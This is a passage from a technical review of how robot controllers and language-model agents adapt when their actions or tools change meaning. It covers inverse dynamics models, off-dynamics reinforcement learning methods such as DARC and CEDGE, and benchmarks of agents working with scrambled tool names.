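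It is also unclear how far agents of this general kind can generalise beyond their training. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that early agents trained by reinforcement learning to adapt using their history generalised little to unfamiliar tasks. One hypothesis is that they only identified the most similar training task. Recent agents do better, but the reason is still unknown.

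### Keeping the route and relearning the commands

When commands swap effects, the best route to a goal often stays the same, so an agent could store the route separately from the commands. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025), for example, a policy chooses from a learned space of action representations, and a decoder translates the choice into a command. When the set of commands changes, the agent adjusts the decoder and keeps the policy.

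Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Q(s, s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*, removed actions from the values altogether. Their critic scores a move from state s to a neighbouring state s':

Q(s, s') = r(s, s') + γ · max Q(s', s''),

where the maximum runs over the neighbours s'' of s'. The agent picks the neighbour with the highest value, and an *inverse dynamics model* I(s, s') names the command that leads there.

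In the corridor, suppose there is no slipping, the reward for entering cell 6 is 1, and γ is 0.9.

| What the robot stores | Before the swap | Correct after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Value of moving from cell 3 to cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Value of moving from cell 3 to cell 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Command that leads from cell 3 to cell 4 | "right" | "left" |
| Ordinary value of "right" in cell 3 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
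| Ordinary value of "left" in cell 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

When actions change their meaning, only the inverse dynamics model has to change. If, in this model, a command has the same effect in every cell, a single move is enough to correct it for every goal, because the model does not depend on the goal. An ordinary critic needs its values corrected in every cell, and a goal-conditioned critic needs them corrected in every cell for every goal.

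Edwards and colleagues tested this in an 11-by-11 grid with one fixed goal. They trained both kinds of critic, shuffled the four commands and let the agents continue learning. The agent with state-pair values recovered much faster. The ordinary agent also learned fairly quickly, probably because its old values were closer to the correct ones than a blank table would have been. In a second test, one command sent the agent back to the start, so confusing it with another erased the agent's progress. State-pair values again led to much faster learning.

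These values have a serious weakness when outcomes are random, because taking the maximum over neighbours treats any state the agent could possibly reach as one it can reach reliably. When Edwards and colleagues made every move in the grid random, the learned values still looked like those for a grid without slipping. The method also did badly on a path beside a windy cliff, where the agent had a 50% chance of falling, because its values didn't account for the falls. It would likewise treat the corridor with the pit as perfectly safe at any slip rate below 1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the side passage on a slippery floor.

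### A plan for a different robot

*How Far I'll Go*, by Ma, Yan and colleagues, applies the same separation to goal-conditioned policies. Its method, GoFAR, learns from recorded data. If the dynamics are deterministic, GoFAR can learn a value V for each position and goal without using the recorded actions. For pushing tasks, the position is the object's, written φ(s), so V doesn't depend on the robot either.

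GoFAR then trains a planner to propose the object's next position. The planner imitates recorded movements of the object, giving each one the weight

max( 0, r(s, g) + γ·V(φ(s'), g) − V(φ(s), g) + 1 ).

A movement that brings the object to a more valuable position gets more weight, and a sufficiently bad one gets none.

Ma and colleagues trained the planner on simulated data from a Fetch robot and used it to guide a different arm, a simulated Franka Panda. The Franka had its own controller, which had learned to push objects only over short distances.

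| Set-up | Success on 100 distant goals |
|---|---|
| Franka's controller alone | 19% |
| Controller guided by the planner | 37% |
| Planner, if the arm had reached every subgoal exactly | 84% |

The planner nearly doubled the success rate without any data from the Franka, but the arm's result was still 47 percentage points below the quality of the plan. This may be partly because the planner proposed all its subgoals in advance and never revised them when the arm fell behind. The experiment also replaced the whole robot and supplied a controller already trained on the new one. If a robot's commands were swapped instead, it would first have to retrain its own controller.

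### Correcting a policy that stays frozen

Large robot policies that follow written instructions have no separate planner, but their commands can serve as a plan because each one implies the motion the original robot would have made. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its commands before they reach the motors.

After each group of actions, an inverse dynamics model trained on the original robot looks at the motion that actually happened and estimates the command ν that would originally have produced it. In the notation of the first section, if the robot issued x, then ν is an estimate of m(x). A motor at half strength gives ν = 0.5·x, so the robot should double its commands. For each direction of movement, RoboAda compares three hypotheses:

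- Nothing has changed, so ν = x.
- The robot scales and offsets every command, so ν = a·x + b.
- The offset b also depends on the robot's state, as when the arm picks up something heavy.

RoboAda weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts new motions, before using those motions to fit a and b. It then chooses the command expected to produce the motion closest to the planned one. Because the hypotheses still include "nothing has changed", RoboAda largely preserves performance on an unchanged robot. AAP does this less well because it starts with no assumptions about what actions do.

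In simulation, RoboAda raised the average success of five policies under eleven physical changes from 27.8% to 62.9%. It found the motors' true strength within four to six groups of actions. Random errors that average out to zero gave it little to correct. It raised Cosmos Policy's success from 72.7% to 93.0% under systematic errors but only from 58.9% to 62.8% under random ones.

*Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents PEA, a method that has the arm make 30 small test movements in empty space before the task. The arm moves along or around one axis at a time, with two steps one way and two steps back. A change in strength makes the response larger or smaller, a delay shifts it in time, and a constant force leaves the arm displaced at the end. Moving along all axes at once gave an error of 13% to 15% in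 the estimated strength, compared with 1.8% for one axis at a time. With altered stiffness, loads or delays, PEA's correction raised Cosmos Policy's success on one set of tasks from 61.0% to 89.7%.

A correction based on the wrong explanation can be worse than none. A delay of one or two steps barely affected Cosmos Policy, which still succeeded in 98% and 92% of episodes. When Liu and colleagues added a version of their method, PEA, that estimated only strength, success fell to 0%. The arm's delayed response to each push arrived during the push in the opposite direction, so the estimated strength could be negative and the correction could reverse the commands. PEA's full model includes delay and avoids this error, but it doesn't cover mixed axes, where a "forward" command, for example, also moves the arm sideways.

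### States that the changed body can't reach

A good plan doesn't help if the robot can no longer carry it out. For example, if a motor has half its strength and the plan calls for full speed, the corrected command would be twice the allowed maximum. PEA has to cap the command at that maximum, so the arm falls behind the plan.

Losing a command can be worse for an agent that learns state-pair values than for one that learns ordinary action values. Suppose a robot that turns in 30-degree steps can no longer turn left. With an ordinary critic, each failed attempt lowers the value of "left", because the robot stays where it is. But state-pair values change only for moves that happen. The robot never again moves directly from its current heading to the one on its left, so the value of that move stays high and the agent keeps proposing it.

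A check on whether proposed states are reachable could solve this. Edwards and colleagues needed one even without a change in dynamics, because their network for continuous tasks proposed states that no single action could reach. The inverse dynamics model outputs a command for the proposed state, a forward model predicts the state that command would lead to, and training penalises the difference between the two states. The method failed on every simulated robot until this check was added. It then matched a strong standard algorithm on several of them, though it did poorly on a humanoid and a two-legged walker. After a dynamics shift, the check would work only once both models had learned the commands' new effects.

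The planner could also set more distant subgoals. If the subgoal is a heading 30 degrees to the left, to be reached within the next dozen steps, the controller can reach it with eleven 30-degree right turns. But it has to find those turns itself, which is a small goal-reaching problem under the new dynamics.

### Effects that vary within an episode

AAP keeps one vector per command, which is a problem if a command has different effects in different places. If ice covers half the floor of a flat, "move ahead" needs two descriptions, but the single vector has to blend them or follow the most recent one. The memory that keeps one bump into a wall from misleading the robot may also delay its response to the ice.

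RoboAda's third hypothesis can represent some effects of this kind. When objects were 100 times heavier than they looked, so the extra load appeared only after the arm grasped them, RoboAda raised average success over the five policies from 59.0% to 72.4%. This 13.4-point gain is useful but much smaller than its 35-point gain over the eleven physical changes.

The effects of actions can also change with time. In *RoboThink* (2026), a language-model agent observes the robot and reports any drift in its movements to the policy, which was trained only with drifts that stayed constant through an episode. When the drift reversed partway through an episode, the reports raised success from 9% to 71% after the agent's instructions were changed to mention that the drift might change. When a downward force appeared only while the robot held an object, success rose from 41% to 59%.

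### Commands that are too dangerous to try

An agent that learns what its commands do by trying them will eventually try a harmful one. Sinii and colleagues warn that Headless-AD might carry out harmful actions before it learns that they are inappropriate. This seems likely, because in their Darkroom tests the agent tried an average of 57 commands out of an average of 70 available. The corridor robot that starts next to the pit has the same problem, since its first command may make it fall in.

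An agent can reduce the risk of testing its actions by choosing where to test them. PEA tests the arm in empty space, where a wrong movement hits nothing, and opens and closes the gripper while it is empty. A variant that moved the arm back afterwards returned it to within 2 mm of its starting point and disturbed no objects. A wheeled robot could test its turns in the middle of a room before approaching stairs. These tests can't reveal anything that depends on contact, such as how heavy an object is.

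Designers can also exempt a command from experimentation. In AAP, "end" keeps a fixed, learned meaning, because it doesn't depend on the motors and trying it once would finish the episode. This is sensible as long as nothing can change what "end" does. If a software fault swapped "end" with one of the turns, the robot would finish the episode the first time it tried that turn.

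## What can a little data from the changed environment achieve?

A few thousand recorded steps from a changed environment can be enough to train a much better policy for it. On simulated robots with altered gravity or friction, the best recent methods score nearly half as well as an expert, using 5,000 such steps and a million from the original environment. But after severe changes, training on the 5,000 steps alone often works better than mixing them with the old data. Researchers have hardly tested this on policies that take a goal as input.

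### Practising in the old environment with a corrected reward

In this setting, an engineer has plenty of data from the source environment and very little from the target, and wants the highest return in the target. The engineer retrains the policy, whereas the policies in the last two sections mostly adapt during use without changing their weights. Retraining makes sense for a lasting change such as a worn motor.

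Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot practise in the source but change its reward so that it avoids moves that wouldn't work in the target. Their method, DARC, tries to make the robot's episodes in the source resemble successful episodes in the target. The ideal probability of an episode is proportional to

Π p_target(s' | s, a) · exp( Σ r(s, a) ),

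where the product and sum run over its steps. The robot actually produces the episode with probability Π p_source(s' | s, a) · π(a | s). (Both also contain the probability of the starting state, which cancels.) Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging over the robot's episodes gives the quantity to maximise:

The policy maximizes E[ Σ ( r + Δr − log π(a | s) ) ], where Δr = log p_target(s' | s, a) − log p_source(s' | s, a).

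The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so this is entropy-regularised training with an extra reward Δr. The extra reward is zero for steps that are equally likely in both environments and negative for steps that are more likely in the source.

DARC estimates Δr without a model of either environment. It trains two classifiers to guess whether a recorded step came from the source or the target. One receives s, a and s', and the other only s and a. By Bayes' rule,

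Δr = log-odds(target | s, a, s') − log-odds(target | s, a).

Suppose the corridor robot has issued "right" 1,000 times in the source, with normal labels, and 100 times in the target, with swapped ones. The command moved it right 900 times in the source and 10 times in the target. Among the steps where "right" moved the robot right, the odds that a step came from the target are 1 to 90. Among all the steps where it issued "right", they are 1 to 10. So Δr is log(1/90) − log(1/10), or −2.20. Subtracting the second term avoids penalizing a step just because there is more source data, and DARC did considerably worse without this subtraction.

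### Why this works for dead commands but not for swapped ones

If left turns stop working in the target environment, DARC heavily penalizes every left turn that succeeds in the source environment and does not penalize right turns. The robot then learns in the source to face left by turning right, which also works in the target.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested a similar change by disabling one joint in a simulated arm, a running cheetah and a four-legged ant. In a fourth task, the target environment had an obstacle behind the cheetah. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat a policy trained directly in the target environment, with a fifth to a tenth as much target data. Continuing to train the source policy in the target environment worked about as well as DARC for the arm and the cheetah with disabled joints.

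Swapping the labels throughout the corridor defeats the method.

| Command and result | Probability in source | Probability in target | Δr |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" moves the robot right | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| "Right" moves the robot left | 0.1 | 0.9 | +2.20 |
| "Left" moves the robot left | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| "Left" moves the robot right | 0.1 | 0.9 | +2.20 |

The correction adds −2.20 to the reward for each intended move and +2.20 for each slip. Because the robot practises in the source environment, the correction averages −1.76 per move under either command. It therefore encourages the robot to finish quickly but not to choose one command over the other. If the reward for reaching the goal is large enough, training still favours "right", and the robot ends up in the pit in more than 99% of target episodes.

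DARC can handle a swap of two actions that affects only part of the environment. In a grid where "up" and "down" were swapped in a single cell, it succeeded in 80% of trials, presumably because the robot could avoid relying on those commands there. An earlier method whose classifier ignored the action never succeeded.

The theory behind DARC requires that every move possible in the target is also possible in the source. The swapped corridor meets this condition, since slips produce every outcome. But the best target policy must also earn a similar return in the source, and "always left" succeeds 99.9% of the time in one and 0.1% in the other. The theorem lets DARC fall short of the best return by twice this gap, which here exceeds the whole range of success rates, so it guarantees nothing. (The proof relies on something stronger, namely that the best target policy's moves are about as likely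 in the source. Similar returns don't ensure this.)

The engineer could solve the corridor by using the same classifiers to reweight the data instead. Weighting each step by exp(Δr) counts a slip 9 times and an intended move 1/9 times. The 100 slips among 1,000 "right" commands then count as 900 steps and the 900 intended moves as 100, which exactly reproduces the target. This requires only that every target move be possible in the source, but it relies on rare events. With a slip rate of 0.1%, a single slip would count 999 times. Eysenbach and colleagues found that this weighting performed poorly in their experiments.

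### A common benchmark

Researchers used to test these methods on environments of their own making, so Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, built a shared benchmark.

| Simulated robots | Tasks | What changes in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Four walking, running or hopping robots | 80 | Friction or gravity (0.1 to 5 times normal), joint ranges, or body proportions |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 18 | Layout of the walls |
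| Robot hand | 24 | Joint ranges or finger lengths |

Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert policy in the target environment. In the main comparison, on a selection of these tasks, each method could train for a million steps in the source environment and 100,000 in the target.

No method did best on every task. PAR, which lowers the reward of source steps whose learned representation doesn't fit the target, did best on the walking robots but failed in the mazes and with the hand. Only DARC and the reweighting method did comparatively well with the hand. Simply training on source and target data together worked well on many tasks. A good score in the source didn't reliably indicate a good score in the target.

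The mazes are the benchmark's closest match to goal-conditioned navigation, and no method achieved a meaningful return in them. Each maze has only one goal, which stays in the same place after the change, so a policy doesn't need the goal as an input. The result shows that the tasks are hard, but not which method suits goal-conditioned policies.

### Filtering, correcting, modelling and generating

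Newer methods mostly learn from recorded data, with no further practice in either environment. They typically use a million steps from the original environment and 5,000 steps (about five full-length episodes) from the changed one.

One option is to discard source data from places where the dynamics differ most. LoDADA, by Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, does this as follows:

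1. It groups the target steps by the state they led to, usually into 30 or 50 clusters, and assigns each source step to the nearest cluster.
2. In each cluster, a classifier tries to tell source from target using only the state and action. The outcomes in a cluster are similar, so if different actions led to them, the dynamics probably differ.
3. It keeps 90% of the source steps in the best-matching clusters, 80% in the middle ones and 70% in the worst.
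4. It trains a policy on the remaining data, giving better-matching steps more weight and keeping the policy close to the recorded target behaviour.

On the 32 gravity and friction tasks, LoDADA averaged 37.7 points. The best earlier method averaged 32.7, and IQL, a standard algorithm for recorded data, averaged 28.0 when trained on both datasets mixed. LoDADA's lead was larger when the amount of added noise varied by region. It also had the highest total on six medium-sized mazes, where changing the layout affects only some places. In the swapped corridor, however, every region differs equally, so local filtering cannot separate regions that match well from those that don't.

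*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the actions in mismatched steps instead of discarding the steps. The method, STC, trains an inverse dynamics model on the target data and uses it to replace the action in each source step with the one that would produce the same movement in the target. In the corridor with swapped labels, STC would rename the commands, which is the correct repair. It would also relabel slips as intended moves, because the model labels every step with the command most likely to cause it. A policy trained on these steps could underestimate the danger near the pit.

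A forward model, also trained on the target data, checks each correction. STC accepts a new action if the prediction error for that action is below λ times the error for the original. The experiments use a λ of 1 or 5, and at 5 the check accepts some corrections that fit the target worse than the original action did.

On 24 tasks with altered gravity or body shape, STC averaged 43.6 points, against 34.1 for the best earlier method and 28.2 for training on mixed data. With 100,000 target steps instead of 5,000, STC's average on four of these tasks rose from 46.2 to 59.1. But on one of the four, a walker with altered proportions, IQL trained on mixed data then scored 75.6 and STC 67.4, so the correction is not always worthwhile when more target data are available.

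*MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) learns a model of the target environment and generates new steps from it. The model has separate action encoders for the source and the target, but one shared network that turns an encoded action into a next state. In the corridor, the shared network could learn what "move one cell right" does from the plentiful source data. The target encoder would then only need to learn that "left" now means "move one cell right". Averaged over four tasks, the model's prediction error was 1.6, against 2.2 for a model trained on target data alone. MOBODY averaged 44.6 points on the 32 gravity and friction tasks.

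Errors in such a model can accumulate when it predicts many steps in a row. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes CEDGE, which generates whole stretches of movement at once. CEDGE trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data, on source episodes. While the model generates a new episode, DARC's pair of classifiers steers it towards steps likely in the target, and another network steers it towards high returns. IQL then trains a policy on the best generated episodes and the target data. CEDGE averaged 47.0 points on the same 32 tasks. For each new target, the engineer can reuse the diffusion model and retrain only the steering networks and the policy, which cut the time on one task from about 9 hours to 5.

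### When old data do harm

These papers usually compare their methods with training on the two datasets combined. Yang et al. also trained IQL on each dataset separately for the cheetah and the two-legged walker. The table averages the published scores for those two robots, including those that Xia et al. and Guo et al. report for their own methods.

| Training | Gravity or friction at 0.5 or 2 times normal | Gravity or friction at 0.1 or 5 times normal |
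|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 42.7 | 8.5 |
| Target data only | 40.3 | 51.6 |
| Both, mixed | 48.9 | 19.7 |
| LoDADA | 52.3 | 33.2 |
| MOBODY | 55.9 | 47.7 |
| CEDGE | 47.2 | 56.2 |

Adding the source data helps when the change is moderate but does great harm when it is severe. After severe changes, only CEDGE beats ignoring the source data, and by less than five points. Much of the newer methods' advantage over training on mixed data in these cases therefore comes from undoing the harm that mixing causes. The comparison covers only two robots, and each score is an average of three to five training runs.

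CEDGE can also do worse than training on source data alone, because its final training leaves out the original source data. With the cheetah at half gravity, CEDGE scored 2.5, while source-only training scored 45.0.

Five episodes are enough to reach 51.6 points, but the target data in these tests come from a controller that already performs about half as well as an expert in the changed environment, so a policy can do well by copying it. An engineer whose robot has just lost a motor won't have recordings of it performing well without that motor. Lyu and colleagues found it difficult to achieve a meaningful score when the target data came from random actions, and LoDADA also got worse as the quality of its target data fell. These results are therefore better evidence about improving a mediocre controller than about recovering from a sudden fault.

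### Further changes after retraining

The target environment may itself change later, for example as a robot's parts wear out. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with a one-legged hopping robot. They trained a policy on source data from a robot with restricted joints and expert data from a normal one, then restricted the normal robot's joints during testing.

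| Later restriction | Loss of score with all the target data | Loss of score with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 17.9% | 56.2% |
| Medium | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Severe | 72.4% | 86.5% |

Qiao and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on little target data overfits to the dynamics in that sample. Their method, DROCO, trains several models on the target data to predict the next state. For each source step, it uses the lowest value among the predicted states in the Bellman equation. It treats target steps normally, so the pessimism applies only to the less trustworthy source data. An adjustable penalty keeps the values from becoming too low or too high. They report that DROCO outperforms earlier methods and holds up better under later changes in dynamics. They also prove a lower bound on its return, which holds only if the later changes are small enough and the predicted states cover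 the outcomes possible in the target environment. A handful of models can't ensure that coverage.

### Would it work with many goals?

None of these papers gives the policy a goal as a separate input. Much of their methods should still apply to goal-conditioned policies, because the dynamics don't depend on the goal. The same pair of DARC classifiers could be used for every goal, and so could STC's corrected actions or MOBODY's model. Hindsight relabelling also seems compatible with DARC. If left turns don't work in the target environment, relabelling would still count a source trip with left turns as a success, but Δr would heavily penalise those turns.

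However, the source and target would have to overlap enough for each goal. If ice covers the only hallway to the front door, the robot may still learn from the old data how to reach the fridge, but not the door. And 5,000 target steps recorded on trips to the fridge may include none in the hallway.

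## Do language-model agents fail in the same way when their tools change?

Language-model agents fail in only partly the same way when their tools change. Like the navigation robots that kept issuing disabled turn commands, they often keep using a tool's old name, even though that name now belongs to a different tool. But the strongest agents usually find the right tool eventually, because they can keep track of what each call did and change their plan. In an August 2026 test, they found it through long searches and missed a deduction that would have required at most six extra calls.

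### A tool call as an action

A language-model agent receives a request in words, such as "find the corrupted log file", and a list of tools, which are programs it can call. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, write such an agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ), where the history

hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

contains the request q and every call and result so far. *EvoBelief* (2026) uses an even more familiar form, π(a | s, q), and keeps it separate from a model W(s' | s, a) of how the environment responds. If q is the goal, this is a goal-conditioned policy, and swapping the names of two tools is an action-semantics shift.

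Language-model agents are only loosely comparable to robots because a robot's command labels have no meaning until training links them to effects, while a language model trained on a great deal of code associates "read_file" with reading a file before it first calls the tool. These associations are strong. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shuffled readable names among tools and found that the internal signal for a tool followed the printed name in five of seven cases.

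A language model can also reason in text between tool calls, so it can state a guess, test it and drop it if it fails, all without changing its weights. Strictly, this is adaptation rather than robustness. Reinforcement learning is also only one part of the model's training, alongside predicting text and imitating examples, so the earlier account of a critic with outdated scores doesn't directly apply.

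### Tools without meaningful names

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated computer with 28 tools for jobs such as listing files, pinging a host or decoding text. It replaces each tool's helpful name with a random code like "fn_efc8", and gives the tool's inputs and outputs coded names too. An agent that calls a tool with the wrong inputs gets an error message listing the right ones.

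An episode consists of five tasks with a budget of 100 actions each. Every task needs four tools and a final submission, so an agent that knew all the tools could finish in 25 actions. Toh and colleagues then added three difficulties, separately and together:

- **Reassignment.** Between tasks, seven of the 28 names move to different tools.
- **Random failures.** A valid call has a 15% chance of returning only a timeout message.
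- **Time windows.** In some tasks, a certain call starts a countdown of ten actions. If the agent doesn't finish in time, the environment resets.

Fifteen models attempted 20 episodes in each condition. An episode counts as complete only if the agent solves all five tasks.

| Condition | Episodes completed | Tasks solved, out of 5 | Models that completed no episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 4.88 | 0 |
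| Hidden names | 32% | 2.31 | 6 |
| Hidden names, random failures | 26% | 2.09 | 7 |
| Hidden names, reassignment | 23% | 1.87 | 10 |
| Hidden names, time windows | 19% | 1.87 | 8 |
| Hidden names, all three | 3% | 0.84 | 13 |

Hiding the names causes most of the drop in performance. Reassignment lowers the average by only another nine points, but this understates its effect because six models were already at zero and could not fall further. Models in the middle fell most, with Gemini 2.5 Pro dropping from 45% to 0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 35%. At the top, Claude Sonnet 5 still completed all 20 episodes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 18 each.

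With all three difficulties combined, only those two Gemini models completed any episodes (20% and 25%). The completion rate is a strict measure, since Sonnet 5 completed no episodes but solved an average of 2.85 tasks out of five. The difficulties probably make each other worse, because an agent that has to search for a renamed tool can easily use up a ten-action window.

Sonnet 5 had a perfect record under reassignment, but it averaged 194 actions per episode, compared with 116 when the hidden names stayed fixed and 26 with ordinary names. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corresponding averages over completed episodes were 152, 81 and 25.

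### Holding on to old names

In one episode, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B had learned which code searched for files. After a reassignment, that code returned empty results. The model attributed the empty results to a wrong file name and kept calling the code with new search patterns.

Toh and colleagues counted outdated calls, in which an agent uses a tool name that reassignment has made invalid. Some are unavoidable, because an agent can only discover a change by making such a call. Reassignment affects a quarter of the names and each task needs four tools, so an agent that relied on a complete, correct list would make about one outdated call per task. Under reassignment alone, Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.7 per task and Sonnet 5 made 2.3. With all three difficulties, Sonnet 5 made 5.3.

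A model can make few outdated calls without being flexible. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost none, but it solved no tasks under reassignment and ended its failed episodes early, so it had probably learned few names that could go out of date.

### The deduction that agents missed

The seven reassigned names form a single cycle, in which each tool takes the name of the next. For example, before the change, A might read a file, B ping a host, C list a directory, D decode text, E list scheduled jobs, F look up user groups and G measure disk usage. After the change, the tool that reads files is called B, the tool that pings hosts is called C, and so on, until the tool that measures disk usage is called A. The agent wants to read a file, so it calls A, which now measures disk usage.

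| Call | Tool that answers | Old name of that tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | Disk usage | G |
| G | User groups | F |
| F | Scheduled jobs | E |
| E | Decode text | D |
| D | List directory | C |
| C | Ping host | B |
| B | Read file | A |

The agent can recognise which tool it has called because each tool keeps its coded output fields. If calling A now runs the disk-usage tool, which used to be called G, then G must now run some other tool and is the natural name to try next. Repeating this step always leads to the missing tool, because names and tools match one to one. In the notation of the first section, the agent calls A, m(A), m(m(A)) and so on until it reaches m⁻¹(A).

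This takes six extra calls, and the agent doesn't need to know in advance that the names form a cycle. Trying the other names at random would take 14 extra calls on average. The chance that at least one of a task's four tools has moved is

1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4) = 0.71,

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. Following the chain should therefore cost 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25, extra calls per task.

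After the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 actions per task beyond the necessary five, and Sonnet 5 used 31.9. Toh and colleagues compare these figures directly with the 4.25 extra actions needed to follow the chain, which is a little unfair. The 4.25 assumes a complete list of tools, but the two models had successfully called only about 21 and 22 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task. They also used 4.8 and 11.4 extra actions per task when no names moved. Subtracting these leaves 18.8 and 20.6 extra actions, still more than four times 4.25.

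A more direct measurement supports the same conclusion. Toh and colleagues measured how often an agent that had just found a changed name called the next name in the chain within three actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% expected from picking at random among the names it knew. Sonnet 5 did so only slightly more often than chance, at 14.1% compared with 10.6%.

### Memory and longer reasoning

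Four of the models also ran with a written memory of what each tool does and which procedures had worked. Each model updated its own memory and saw it before every action. Under reassignment, memory raised these models' average completion rate by 14 percentage points. With all three difficulties, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10 of 20 episodes with memory, up from 4 without it.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. It cut Qwen's outdated calls from 3.7 to 2.1 per task, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.4 to 2.8, perhaps because Claude failed to delete old entries. Memory also did not lead Gemini 3.1 Pro to the deduction, even though it could hold the old names Gemini needed. Gemini followed the chain 12.8% of the time, not clearly more than the 10.9% expected by chance.

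More reasoning before each action helped a lot. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate under reassignment from 10% to 90%, and Sonnet 5's from 60% to 100%. Gemini's output per solved task stayed about the same length, while Sonnet 5's was longest at low effort, where it wasted more output on failed attempts. With more reasoning, Sonnet 5 also made fewer calls to names it had already tried (132 per episode instead of 164). These measurements don't really support Toh and colleagues' description of the improvement as more brute-force search requiring more computation. Longer reasoning evidently made the search less wasteful, but it didn't make Sonnet 5 any more likely to follow the chain.

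### What newer models can do

These scores come from older models, and nobody seems to have published ScrambleToolBench results for newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra. The closest evidence on hidden names comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games in which the agent has to discover what its inputs do and what the goal is. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. In the first set-up, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent built on Anthropic's Fable 5 that finished all 25 public games with 57% of the actions people needed.

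Unknown actions are therefore much less of an obstacle than the ScrambleToolBench averages suggest. But the rules of these games are fixed, so the results don't show how well the models would perform if the inputs swapped effects halfway through a game.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules without warning. Agents see cases described by several numbers, for example in finance or healthcare, and choose one of four responses to each. A hidden rule determines which response is best, and the agents can test it on cases they make up. Partway through, one factor in the rule is replaced with a new one, and the effect of another is reversed.

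On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. Six of the eight models had learned to beat chance before the change. Those six lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after it and never fully recovered. Agents had more trouble with the reversed factor than with the replacement. They found only the replacement in 17.7% of episodes and only the reversal in 4.1%.

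This is indirect evidence about tools, because the names of the four responses stay the same and only the rule for choosing between them changes. But it suggests that newer models still have trouble detecting when something they learned earlier is no longer true.

### Noticing a change and understanding it

Most software changes are more ordinary than a cycle of seven names. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal and changed something that a successful solution had relied on. For example, a folder where the agent would normally save its work might become read-only. The request stayed the same, and the task could still be solved.

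On one set of 140 tasks, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the tools changed. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. A model's success on the original tasks poorly predicted how much it dropped, since GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 89.4% to 74.2%. These drops are probably larger than an ordinary software update would cause, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the original solution.

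Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered 72% of the loss on average. Many agents noticed the change without being told. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker agents more often retried what had just failed.

### Training for change

Reinforcement learning on unmodified tasks doesn't close this gap. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on unmodified terminal tasks, its success on such tasks rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, but its success on changed tasks rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions raised success on new changed tasks to 27.6%, with almost no loss of success on unmodified ones. This remedy is much like dynamics randomisation for robots.

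Training by imitation can make a model ignore a change described in its input. Lv and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to copy recorded tool calls, then kept a familiar tool name but rewrote its description to forbid using it. Accuracy fell by 50.4 points. Adding altered examples to the training data, including renamed tools and unexpected errors, reduced the drop to 4.1 points. A version trained by reinforcement learning handled misleading names better, but both versions did badly when two tools had to run in the opposite order from training. Unlike a robot that has to discover that a motor is dead, these models were given the correct information.

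In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to explore helps when the environment changes mid-task. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model on expert solutions and another on examples of exploring the surroundings before starting the task. The models did household chores in a text-based simulation, and the researchers moved the target object at a random moment.

| Model | Success, object stays | Success, object moves | Went to look elsewhere |
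|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.5% | 45.6% | 62.8% |
| Trained on expert solutions | 78.2% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| Trained to explore first | 87.1% | 79.5% | 80.9% |

After an object was moved, the success rate fell by 12.9 percentage points for the untrained model, 13.4 for the model trained on expert solutions, and 7.6 for the model trained to explore, which also finished sooner after the move. Liu and colleagues write that the untrained model lost the most, but it lost more than the expert-trained model only as a share of its original success. With 134 games in the standard test set, the difference between losses of 7.6 and 13.4 points could easily be due to chance. As in the mid-task tests with robot arms, moving an object doesn't change the effects of actions, so an agent can pass this test without adjusting to a change in what its actions do.

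## Does robustness require a model of how the world works?
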